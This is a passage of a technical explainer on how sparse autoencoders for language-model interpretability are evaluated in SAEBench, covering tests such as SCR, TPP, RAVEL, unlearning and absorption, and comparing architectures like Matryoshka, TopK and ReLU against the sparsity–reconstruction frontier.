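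In the 2024 paper's results for the most successful SAEs, deleting gender latents raised the professor/nurse classifier's accuracy on profession from 0.72 to 0.91 with Pythia-70M, a small model. The classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 0.77 to 0.52, almost chance.

With Gemma-2-2B, the biased classifier relied mostly on profession from the start, with an accuracy of 0.86 on profession and 0.64 on gender. This left little bias to remove, so the researchers reversed the task. They deleted profession latents and measured the classifier's accuracy on gender, which rose to 0.83.

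The classifier can't start out accurate on both profession and gender. One answer can be right about both for male professors and female nurses, but for everyone else in the balanced set, an answer that is right about profession is wrong about gender. The two accuracies therefore average at most 0.75, and a classifier that is very accurate on one has room to improve only on the other.

SCR results can differ greatly between the two directions. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, Neuronpedia's scorecard (*gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*) shows −0.02 in one direction and 0.33 in the other when the test deletes 500 latents. SAEBench averages the results over four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories. For the Amazon pairs, the unwanted signal is the review's sentiment.

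The score also depends on $N$. For the same SAE, it is 0.13 with two latents deleted, 0.41 with 50 and 0.34 with 500. The main SAEBench results use $N = 20$ because a person could reasonably inspect that many latents by hand. The 2024 version also had an optional filter, in which a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, discarded latents that seemed irrelevant to the concept. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench omits it.

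A sparse autoencoder scores high on SCR only if a small group of latents holds all the gender information the classifier can use (completeness) and those latents don't also encode profession (isolation). Deleting a latent that mixes the two damages the profession signal the classifier is supposed to keep.

The sparsity–reconstruction frontier reflects completeness only in part. After deleting latents, SAEBench adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back to the activation vector, so the classifier can still use any gender information that the SAE failed to capture. A better reconstruction leaves less of that information in the error. But the frontier doesn't measure how many latents share the captured information. If 200 latents share it and only one or two fire on any token, L0 can be low even though deleting 20 latents leaves most of the concept in place.

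### Damaging one classifier and sparing the others

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), from the same 2024 paper as SCR, works on any text sorted into classes, whereas SCR needs data with two labels that can be made to correlate. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five categories of Amazon products. It trains a yes-or-no classifier for each class. It then deletes the latents that contribute most to each classifier in turn, and each time measures the accuracy of all five classifiers again.

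Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of class $j$'s classifier before any deletion, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after deleting the latents selected for class $i$. The SAEBench paper prints the score as

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_{i,j} - A_j) - \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_{i,j} - A_j).$$

As printed, the formula has the wrong sign. Deleting the accountant latents should lower the accountant classifier's accuracy, which makes the first term negative, and should leave the others alone, which makes the second term about zero. The best SAEs would therefore get the most negative scores. The published scores are positive because they measure the gap in damage:

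$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

For example, deleting 20 of the 32,768 latents in a Matryoshka SAE lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2787 for the intended classifiers and 0.1704 for the others, according to a result file on Hugging Face. The score is the difference, 0.1083.

Deletions with very different effects can get similar scores. In this file, the biographies and the product reviews both score about 0.11. On the biographies, the intended classifiers lost 0.430 and the others lost 0.320, so the deletion damaged nearly everything. On the reviews, the losses were 0.127 and 0.021, so the deletion was precise but weak. As the number of deleted latents increases from 2 to 500, the score falls from 0.18 to 0.07 on the biographies but rises from 0.01 to 0.33 on the reviews.

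A high TPP score depends mainly on isolation, but it also requires enough completeness for the deletion to lower the probe's accuracy. Isolation doesn't improve a sparse autoencoder's position on the frontier, because a single latent for two concepts that often appear together uses less of the L0 budget than two separate latents.

### Changing the language model's answers

SCR and TPP use stored activations to measure how a deletion affects a small classifier, not whether it changes the language model's behavior. RAVEL and the unlearning test put altered activations back into the model.

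RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues created to evaluate interpretability methods in general, tests whether an intervention can change one fact about an entity without changing related facts. In the standard example, an intervention changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language Parisians speak stays French. SAEBench tests the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. It keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate.

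To change the country that the model associates with Paris, the test encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE. It copies the values of certain latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and runs the rest of the model on it. A binary mask determines which latents to copy. SAEBench trains the mask on 7,000 examples, half for changing the target attribute and half for preserving the others, and evaluates it on 3,000 more.

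The cause score is the rate at which the target attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score is the rate at which other attributes stay the same. The disentanglement score is their average. For the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin measured 0.676 for cause and 0.736 for isolation, or 0.706 overall. An intervention that changed nothing would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so the scale effectively starts at about 0.5. SAEBench's reference method, which is not limited to SAE latents, reaches 0.87.

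A high RAVEL score requires both steerability, meaning that changing latents changes the model's output as intended, and isolation, meaning that other answers stay the same. Unlike SCR and TPP, RAVEL doesn't add the reconstruction error back, because doing so tended to lower the scores by about 0.02. The model therefore works from the SAE's reconstruction, and a poor reconstruction can disrupt the answers that should stay the same. The frontier measures reconstruction quality, but not whether country and language use different latents.

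The unlearning test measures whether suppressing latents can remove a model's knowledge of one area and leave the rest. Farrell and colleagues' procedure selects latents that are active on specialised biology text but rarely on ordinary text, and suppresses them while the model answers two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set is WMDP-bio, which covers hazardous biology. The other comes from four unrelated subjects in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark: US history, geography, computer science and human ageing.

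Both sets include only questions that the unaltered model answers correctly in every ordering of the options, so accuracy starts at 1. SAEBench tries 16 combinations of settings for each SAE, keeps those that leave MMLU accuracy above 0.99, and takes the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among them. For example, a setting that cut biology accuracy to 0.50 would not count if it also cut MMLU accuracy to 0.97. The score therefore reflects an SAE's best result under a strict limit on side effects, not its typical performance.

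Unlearning measures how well a sparse autoencoder's latents can steer the model with few side effects, not whether a few latents capture a concept completely. Karvonen and colleagues point out that strongly altering a few important latents can change the model's behaviour even when many other latents also represent the concept. The frontier does not directly measure steerability or side effects, since training does not test what happens when a latent takes a value it would not normally have.

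### Examining the latents themselves

The absorption score measures a fault in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire because a more specific latent fires in its place. To test for this, SAEBench trains a classifier for each letter of the alphabet on the model's activations to detect tokens that start with that letter. The classifier's weights give a direction $p$, which the test treats as the model's true feature for the letter.

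The test then uses k-sparse probing to find the SAE's main latent for each letter. It adds a second main latent if this raises the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, by more than 0.03, and continues in the same way. Absorption occurs on a token if the main latents account for less of the activation along $p$ than is actually there, and other latents supply some of it. The score for the token is

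$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p},$$

where "abs" stands for the absorbing latents. Suppose the activation for "short" extends 5 units along the direction for the letter S. The main S latent supplies 1 unit and a latent for the word "short" supplies 3. The score is then $3/4$, or 0.75. SAEBench averages this over all test tokens whose first letter the classifier identifies correctly, then subtracts the result from 1 so that higher is better.

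In the published settings, any latent other than the main ones counts as absorbing if it points even slightly along $p$. The first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, was stricter. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it counted absorption only when the main latents missed the letter completely and one other latent supplied at least 40% of the activation along $p$, so absorption scores from the two releases are not comparable.

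A good absorption score means that a latent fires wherever its concept is present. Optimizing for the sparsity–reconstruction frontier discourages this, because L0 is lower when one latent fires instead of two.

Automated interpretability measures how well a short description of a latent predicts when it fires. The automated study in the JumpReLU paper also measured this. SAEBench samples 1,000 latents that are not dead and uses GPT-4o mini both to write the descriptions and to make the predictions. For each latent, GPT-4o mini is given 14 new texts in random order, four known to activate the latent and ten random, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions.

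If the latent does not activate on the random texts, a judge that always answered "no" would score $10/14$, or 0.71. Chanin measured averages between 0.82 and 0.87 for four widely used SAEs, so scores can differ between SAEs only within a fairly narrow range.

This is the only downstream score that samples the whole dictionary. The others use only the latents that best match a chosen concept, which leaves out the thousands that match none. But it tests only whether we can predict a latent's activation from its description, not whether the latent affects the model as the description suggests. Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly note in *Interpretability Evals for Dictionary Learning* that their own tests of this kind capture only one notion of interpretability. Whether latents can be described doesn't directly affect an autoencoder's position on the frontier, although sparsity may help indirectly,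 since a latent that fires rarely may be easier to describe.

### Which scores depend on reconstruction?

Chanin ran an experiment that shows which scores involve reconstruction at all. He shuffled the decoder of the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but received another latent's direction. This ruins the reconstruction without changing L0, so the altered SAE would fall far short of the frontier.

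| Test | What it mainly rewards | Original decoder | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing, $k = 5$ | Few latents per concept | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | Few latents per concept | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | Predictable activations | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| SCR, 10 latents | Completeness and isolation | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | Isolation | 0.046 | 0.004 |
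| RAVEL | Steerability and isolation | 0.697 | 0.290 |

The probing and automated interpretability scores are unaffected because they use only the encoder, not the reconstruction. The frontier could still predict them, since training shapes the encoder and decoder together. The other three scores drop sharply. RAVEL falls well below 0.5, probably because the garbled reconstruction also disrupts the answers that should have stayed the same.

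Shuffling the decoder directions makes SCR, TPP and RAVEL scores collapse, which shows that these scores depend on each direction matching its latent. Shuffling does far more damage than any difference between trained designs, so this result doesn't show that a small improvement in reconstruction raises the scores.

### Diagnostic tests and practical tasks

Some of these tests check whether an SAE has a desirable property, and others use it for a task that someone might want done. Karvonen and colleagues consider most of their tests practically relevant but describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind are stricter, and call a task practical only if it can be described without mentioning interpretability.

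By that criterion, unlearning is the clearest practical task in SAEBench. A developer might want a model to lose hazardous knowledge and wouldn't care whether the method involved latents. However, the score covers only one subject, because Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the benchmark, performed well enough on only one of the available unlearning datasets.

SCR only partly measures practical usefulness. Repairing a biased classifier is a real task, and SHIFT could help someone who has no gender labels. But SCR uses gender labels to choose the latents, and someone with those labels could often collect balanced data and retrain the classifier instead. The score therefore measures whether an SAE would suit the task under easier conditions than usual.

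How closely probing resembles a practical task depends on $k$, the number of latents the classifier uses. Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing for their study because people already use classifiers on activations, for example to detect safety-relevant properties. They found that classifiers with more latents did better, and used 16 or 128 latents in their main experiments. Someone who just wants an accurate classifier has no reason to limit it to one latent, so accuracy at $k = 1$ is mostly useful for diagnosing how the SAE divides up concepts.

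TPP, RAVEL, absorption and automated interpretability are diagnostic tests. Breaking a classifier for accountants or making a model place Paris in Japan can show what an SAE has learned, but neither result is useful in itself. An SAE design could therefore lead on most of SAEBench's downstream scores before anyone had shown that it does a practical job better.

Diagnostic scores can still reveal faults that matter in practice. SAEBench gives the example of a latent that fires on 95% of the tokens starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Its description would look right and it would pass most spot checks, but anyone using a latent with the same fault to monitor a model would miss some cases without knowing which.

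## Do the architectures that lead the frontier also lead on downstream tests?

The frontier predicts large differences between designs fairly well. The original ReLU SAE reconstructs worst and also scores lowest on most downstream tests. But the frontier doesn't predict which of the newer designs is best, and using it to choose a sparsity or a width can lead researchers to a less useful SAE.

### ReLU against its successors

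Karvonen and colleagues tested SCR and TPP on three SAE architectures in their 2024 study of concept erasure. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on 200 million tokens and took JumpReLU SAEs from the Gemma Scope suite. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with up to 50 latents deleted, TopK and JumpReLU clearly beat ReLU on both scores. Their SCR scores peaked at an L0 between 20 and 100.

This order matches the frontier, where TopK and JumpReLU both reconstruct better than ReLU at a given L0. The JumpReLU result is weaker evidence than the TopK result, because Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope SAEs separately and for much longer.

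The advantage also showed up in the repair task that SCR imitates. Marks and colleagues used ReLU SAEs at 16 places in Pythia-70M to repair a biased professor/nurse classifier, raising its accuracy on profession from 59% to 88%. Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% with a single TopK SAE on layer 4, while ReLU SAEs on the residual stream of layers 3 and 4 reached only 79%.

A badly trained baseline can make reconstruction and usefulness appear to conflict, as seems to have happened with absorption in SAEBench. In the first release, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues took this as a warning that pursuing better reconstruction had led the field to designs with a serious hidden fault. They then improved their training method for ReLU SAEs, and in the March 2025 release ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. They now think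 the original ReLU SAEs scored well because so many of their latents were dead.

### Seven designs trained alike

SAEBench reduces that risk by training every design the same way. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. The SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and their L0 ranges from 20 to about 1,000.

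The seven designs are ReLU, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, a version of Matryoshka that uses the BatchTopK rule, and P-anneal. P-anneal is a ReLU SAE whose sparsity penalty gradually changes during training from the sum of the activations towards a count of the active latents.

On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, the architectures rank as follows by loss recovered, from best to worst: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. The paper plots the downstream scores in charts and describes only parts of their order in words. The table lists the architectures the paper names as best and worst, mostly for L0 between 40 and 200, with a dash where the paper names none.

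| Score | Best design | Worst design | L0 with the best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK | ReLU | High |
| k-sparse probing, $k = 1$ | Matryoshka, by little if at all | – | Moderate |
| SCR, 20 latents | Matryoshka | ReLU | Moderate |
| TPP, 20 latents | Matryoshka | ReLU | High, above 400 |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | ReLU | High, above 400 |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | ReLU | High |
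| Automated interpretability | – | – | Low |
| Unlearning | – | – | – |

We can check how often the frontier gets the order right by comparing designs two at a time. Seven designs make 21 pairs. For SCR, the reported results settle 11 of them:

- The frontier is right about seven pairs. ReLU loses to all six other designs, and Matryoshka beats P-anneal.
- It is wrong about four pairs, because Matryoshka beats BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated.

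The ten unsettled pairs are those among BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal, which Karvonen and colleagues found were often hard to tell apart on SAEBench. These pairs include most of the comparisons in the 2024 architecture papers, such as JumpReLU against Gated and BatchTopK against TopK. Those papers reported real improvements in reconstruction, but SAEBench provides little evidence that the improvements made the latents more useful.

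The count is the same for TPP and RAVEL. The frontier mispredicts one more pair for absorption, where P-anneal consistently beats Gated even though Gated recovers more of the loss.

### Is there a correlation coefficient?

Neither SAEBench nor the concept-erasure study reports a correlation between reconstruction and any downstream score.

Kendall's tau would be one suitable statistic. It is the number of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses tau to compare the interpretability of SAEs with how well they steer a model, across 30 SAEs for each of three language models, but doesn't apply it to the frontier.

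The pair counts above limit the possible values of tau between the frontier and SCR. Tau would be $(17 - 4)/21$, or 0.62, if the two agreed on all ten unsettled pairs, and $(7 - 14)/21$, or −0.33, if they disagreed on all ten. Even at 0.62, the frontier could fail to predict the winner, because Matryoshka accounts for only four pairs.

In his 2026 audit of SAEBench, Chanin ranked sets of four SAEs on every score that was steady enough to be informative, then averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of scores. The average was 0.44 for two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 of 50 or 100, and 0.08 for four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested levels. These averages don't isolate the pairs that match a reconstruction score with a downstream one, and four SAEs are very few to rank. They do suggest that SAEBench's scores give more similar rankings when the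 differences between SAEs are large than when they are small.

### Where the two rankings part

Matryoshka is the clearest case of a design that is more useful than its reconstruction would predict. Karvonen and colleagues count it as best on five of SAEBench's eight metrics, all five of them downstream, although it comes fifth of seven on loss recovered. They report that it outperforms other designs by 30–40% on SCR and absorption. Its nested training objective makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate but also makes the SAE less likely to break up general concepts.

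Matryoshka's lead is clearest with 65,000 latents, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it may shrink or vanish in smaller dictionaries. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka is often no better than the other designs. The probing result is less certain than the other four, since the paper calls Matryoshka the best design but the accompanying update calls it only "near best".

With 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, ReLU has the best probing accuracy of any design when the classifier may use only one latent, even though it is clearly worse on the frontier. Most designs reconstruct about equally well between an L0 of 100 and 500, but ReLU and P-anneal remain behind.

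Shrinkage may partly explain ReLU's lead on this test. It directly harms ReLU's reconstruction, but a logistic regression classifier can undo uniform shrinkage with a larger weight, so shrinkage needn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues don't test this explanation. The scores on this test are also close together, so ReLU's lead is small.

On unlearning, ReLU SAEs perform comparably to the other designs. This result is easier to reconcile with their poor reconstruction, because the unlearning test changes only a few latents and keeps the best of 16 settings. An SAE can do well if it happens to have a few good latents for biology.

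### The best sparsity depends on the task

The table also shows that, when the design stays the same, loss recovered, TPP, RAVEL and absorption improve as L0 rises. Automated interpretability tends to be better at a low L0, while probing and SCR are usually best at intermediate values. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise.

TPP and RAVEL scores were unexpectedly higher at an L0 above 400 than in the range of 20 to 200 where researchers usually work. One proposed explanation is that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each active latent, which makes it harder to change one concept without disturbing another. But SCR also depends on separating concepts and doesn't show the same pattern, so this can't be the full explanation.

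*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Its baselines are ordinary Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M.

| L0 | Explained variance | TPP | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.722 | 0.102 | 0.198 |
| 40 | 0.774 | 0.182 | 0.258 |
| 80 | 0.823 | 0.270 | 0.201 |
| 160 | 0.878 | 0.302 | 0.084 |

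The SAE with the highest explained variance has the best TPP score and the worst SCR score. The SCR score at an L0 of 160 is a third of the score at 40, a much larger difference than most of those between designs.

### Wider dictionaries reconstruct better but separate concepts worse

As the dictionary grows from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improve in every design. Absorption gets worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. SCR also gets worse in most designs when the number of deleted latents stays the same, but it generally improves in Matryoshka.

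SCR may fall because deleting 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary, about 0.5% of 4,096 latents but only 0.03% of 65,536. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by deleting between 5 and 500 latents at the two larger widths, and most designs still did worse at the larger of the two. They suspect feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specialised latents in a large one, so deleting a few of them leaves the rest of the concept in place.

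ReLU's SCR score also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, although it remained the lowest of all the designs. Matryoshka is therefore not the only design that benefits from width, contrary to what one of the paper's headings suggests. The paper mentions ReLU's improvement only in a chart's caption.

A shortage of training data might also contribute to the pattern. All the SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, so each latent in a wide dictionary had fewer examples to learn from. But the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained for much longer and show similar trends. As width increases from 16,000 to 1 million latents on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, loss recovered and automated interpretability improve while absorption, SCR and TPP get worse. A data shortage is therefore less likely to be the main cause, at least at the smaller widths.

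Choosing the width by reconstruction can therefore make an SAE worse for some uses. For most designs, the widest dictionary has the best reconstruction at a given L0. It is the right choice for getting latents with accurate short descriptions, but it would be a poor choice for removing a concept by deleting a few latents.

### How far the SAEBench results extend

Most of the disagreement between the rankings comes from one language model. On Pythia-160M, reconstruction trends are similar to those on Gemma-2-2B, but the results for SCR, TPP, probing and absorption are quite different, and Matryoshka has no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think a small model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for these tests to work properly.

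If this explanation is right, Pythia is a poor test of Matryoshka, whose advantage should appear in larger models. But the advantage might instead depend on something particular to Gemma-2-2B. The seven-design comparison covers only these two models, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Probing gives limited evidence because its scores vary little between designs, widths and sparsities. Gao and colleagues had the same problem and called their own probing measure "quite noisy" even with 61 tasks. All the SAEs beat a classifier that reads single coordinates of the residual stream, but the test separates SAEs from that baseline much better than it separates them from one another.

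The unlearning test uses a single set of biology questions, and the choice of layer can affect scores more than anything else. On the last layer tested in each Gemma model (layer 19 of the smaller model and layer 31 of the larger), Gemma Scope SAEs of every width scored close to zero. Comparing designs at such a layer would show no differences, however good or bad the SAEs were.

On SCR and TPP, the relative differences between designs stay about the same when the test deletes anywhere from 5 to 50 latents, but not when it deletes 500.

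### Do later improvements raise both?

Researchers have since proposed other changes to SAEs and reported both reconstruction and downstream scores. These papers are a more direct test than a ranking of seven designs, because each compares SAEs with and without one change.

**AbsTopK** (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) improved both the sparsity–reconstruction frontier and downstream results. It changes the TopK rule to keep the $k$ activations that are largest in absolute value, so it can keep negative ones. One latent can then represent a contrast, such as "man" when positive and "woman" when negative, which takes two latents in an ordinary SAE.

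On two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU and preserved the model's predictions better at most sparsities. It also won 40 of the 48 downstream comparisons (six scores on each of eight layers), tied one and lost seven. It won on SCR and TPP at every layer. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, its SCR score was 0.27, compared with 0.20 for TopK and 0.22 for JumpReLU. It lost twice each on unlearning, RAVEL and probing, and once on absorption.

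The agreement may partly result from how latents are counted. Each AbsTopK latent can be positive or negative, so it can represent two opposite directions, and an AbsTopK SAE resembles an ordinary SAE with up to twice the width. Deleting 20 of its latents can therefore remove up to 40 directions. The extra effective width would favour AbsTopK on reconstruction, and the extra deletions would favour it on SCR, even if its directions were no better. Comparing it with a TopK SAE of twice the width, and deleting twice as many latents from the TopK SAE, would show how much of the gain remains.

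**Whitening** worsened reconstruction but improved at least one downstream score. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) rotated and rescaled the activations before encoding them, so that every direction had the same variance and no two were correlated, then reversed the transformation after decoding. The table gives their results averaged over Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, two widths and several sparsities.

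| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Probing, $k = 1$ | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The TopK results are easier to interpret because whitening leaves their L0 fixed at 80 or 160. Accuracy with one latent rose by 5.5 percentage points, while both measures of reconstruction fell. The small changes in SCR and TPP were not statistically significant.

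SCR and TPP also rose for the ReLU SAEs, by 54% and 372%. But for these SAEs, Sarawatula and Klindt fixed the penalty coefficient rather than L0. The penalty applies to the whitened activations, so the same coefficient may produce a different number of active latents. Since SCR and TPP depend strongly on L0, some of the improvement could come from a change in sparsity. The probing gain doesn't have this problem, because it is almost the same size in the TopK SAEs, where L0 is fixed.

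Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening makes reconstruction worse because it gives equal importance to every direction, including those that are mostly noise. An SAE may then use some of its latents to represent noise. Whitening could also help probing if some useful concepts lie along low-variance directions, which an ordinary SAE is less likely to represent.

The unwhitened columns also support the 2024 result. TopK had better reconstruction than ReLU and much better SCR and TPP scores, although the two designs had different sparsities. They were nearly equal on probing.

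**Masking** had no consistent effect on whether the two moved together. Narayanaswamy and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the tokens in the training text with an ellipsis before running the language model. They hoped to separate words and concepts that usually occur together, since such pairs encourage absorption. They tested this on Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents. The table shows the change in each score in percentage points, where a positive number is always an improvement.

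| Model | L0 | Explained variance | Absorption | Probing | TPP | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 20 | −0.9 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.3 | +0.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 40 | −0.5 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 80 | +0.1 | +1.8 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +11.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | −0.4 | +3.8 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40 | +0.4 | +1.4 | +4.0 | −0.4 | +7.1 |
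| Gemma-2-2B | 80 | +0.4 | −1.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 160 | +1.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1.6 | +4.3 |

At an L0 of 20 on Pythia, explained variance fell and all four downstream scores rose, but this pattern doesn't appear in the other rows of the table. Across the whole table, a downstream score moved in the same direction as explained variance in 13 of 32 cases, which is close to what one would expect if the two were unrelated.

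Many of these changes are too small to interpret. All eight explained variance scores for Gemma are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the software rounded them to a low-precision number format. One step in that format is about 0.4 percentage points, so three of the four changes for Gemma are a single step. The tables also have no error bars.

The trade-off is more convincing where Narayanaswamy and colleagues varied the amount of masking. On Pythia at an L0 of 20, they raised the share of masked tokens from zero to 20%, 30% and 50%. Each increase lowered explained variance, from 72.2% to 69.5% overall, and reduced absorption, with the absorption score improving from 86.1% to 89.6%.

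## Why do Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct worse but separate concepts better?

An SAE can lower its L0 without reconstructing any worse by encoding a general concept in the latents for its special cases. Ordinary training rewards this, and it improves the SAE's position relative to the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, although the general concept no longer has a reliable latent. The Matryoshka objective penalises it, so a Matryoshka SAE does this less. It therefore reconstructs worse at a given sparsity, but it keeps general latents that can be used for probing and concept removal.

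### Three ways to save active latents

Suppose concept A occurs on 20% of tokens, and concept B occurs on 5%. B is a special case of A, just as "comma" is a special case of "punctuation mark". The language model represents them with orthogonal unit vectors $a$ and $b$. Ignoring everything else, the activation vector is $a$ on 15% of tokens, $a + b$ on 5%, and zero on the rest.

The obvious dictionary has one latent for each concept and reconstructs perfectly. One latent is active on 15% of tokens and the other two on 5% each, so the average L0 is $0.15 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.25$.

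A second dictionary could change the B latent's decoder direction to $a + b$ and keep the A latent inactive whenever B is present. The reconstruction is still perfect, but no token activates more than one latent, so L0 falls to 0.20. This is feature absorption, and the absorbing dictionary is strictly better on the frontier. But its A latent misses a quarter of A's cases. If half the examples in a test contain A, a probe that reads only this latent will be right 87.5% of the time, compared with 100% for the first dictionary. Deleting the latent would also fail to remove A from the tokens where B is present.

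Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that the ordinary loss favours this outcome. They considered a family of dictionaries with a parameter $\delta$, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

- The A latent has encoder direction $a - \delta b$ and decoder direction $a$.
- The B latent has encoder direction $b$ and decoder direction $b + \delta a$.

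When both concepts are present, the A latent's activation is $1 - \delta$ and the B latent's is 1. The decoder outputs $(1-\delta)a + (b + \delta a) = a + b$, so the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. In our example, the sum of activations penalized by the L1 term averages $0.25 - 0.05\delta$, so increasing absorption lowers the penalty without raising the reconstruction error.

The proof lets the B latent's decoder direction grow longer, which real training usually prevents. If decoder directions have length 1, the B latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ under full absorption. The average sum of activations is then about 0.22, still below 0.25.

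The same paper traces a real case in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent seems to detect tokens that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction is only slightly aligned with the model's direction for the letter S, about a fifth as much as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of "starts with S". Deleting it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Once the researchers had removed the S direction from the latent, deleting it had no significant effect, so the model was using the absorbed information.

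Absorption doesn't require such a strict hierarchy. In a toy experiment where 5% of B's occurrences came without A, the A latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

Feature splitting goes further and removes the general latent altogether. If an SAE has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, each latent's decoder direction can include the general punctuation direction. Every punctuation mark then needs one active latent instead of two. Each latent may be easy to describe, but none detects punctuation in general.

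Feature composition merges concepts that have no hierarchy. If ten colours and ten shapes occur in every combination, an SAE could learn 20 latents and use two for each object, or learn 100 latents such as "red triangle" and use one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the objects perfectly. The second has half the L0 but no latent for red.

Splitting and composition both use extra latents to reduce the number that are active, so a wider dictionary gives an SAE more room for them. Bussmann and colleagues cite a result by Leask and colleagues that when an SAE doubles in width, only about a third of the larger SAE's latents represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts the smaller SAE already represented, but more sparsely. Chanin and colleagues also found more absorption in the wider and sparser Gemma Scope SAEs. This helps explain why most designs in SAEBench reconstructed better but scored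 worse on absorption and SCR as they got wider.

### The nested loss

A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once, each containing the previous one, like Russian dolls. If the dictionary sizes are $\mathcal{M} = \{m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n\}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

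where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. The first latents appear in every term, so they have to reconstruct as much as possible without help from the others. This pushes general concepts towards the front. Later latents can specialise, but an early latent can't leave a gap for them to fill, because some terms of the loss exclude them.

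We can see the effect by adding a prefix that contains only the A latent to the A/B example. The latent's activation is 1 whenever it fires. If it fires on all of A's tokens, the prefix misses only $b$ on the 5% that include B. The squared length of $b$ is 1, so the prefix's average error is 0.05. An absorbing A latent doesn't fire on those tokens, so the prefix misses all of $a + b$, which has squared length 2, and the average error is 0.10. The nested loss therefore penalises absorption, which the ordinary loss rewards.

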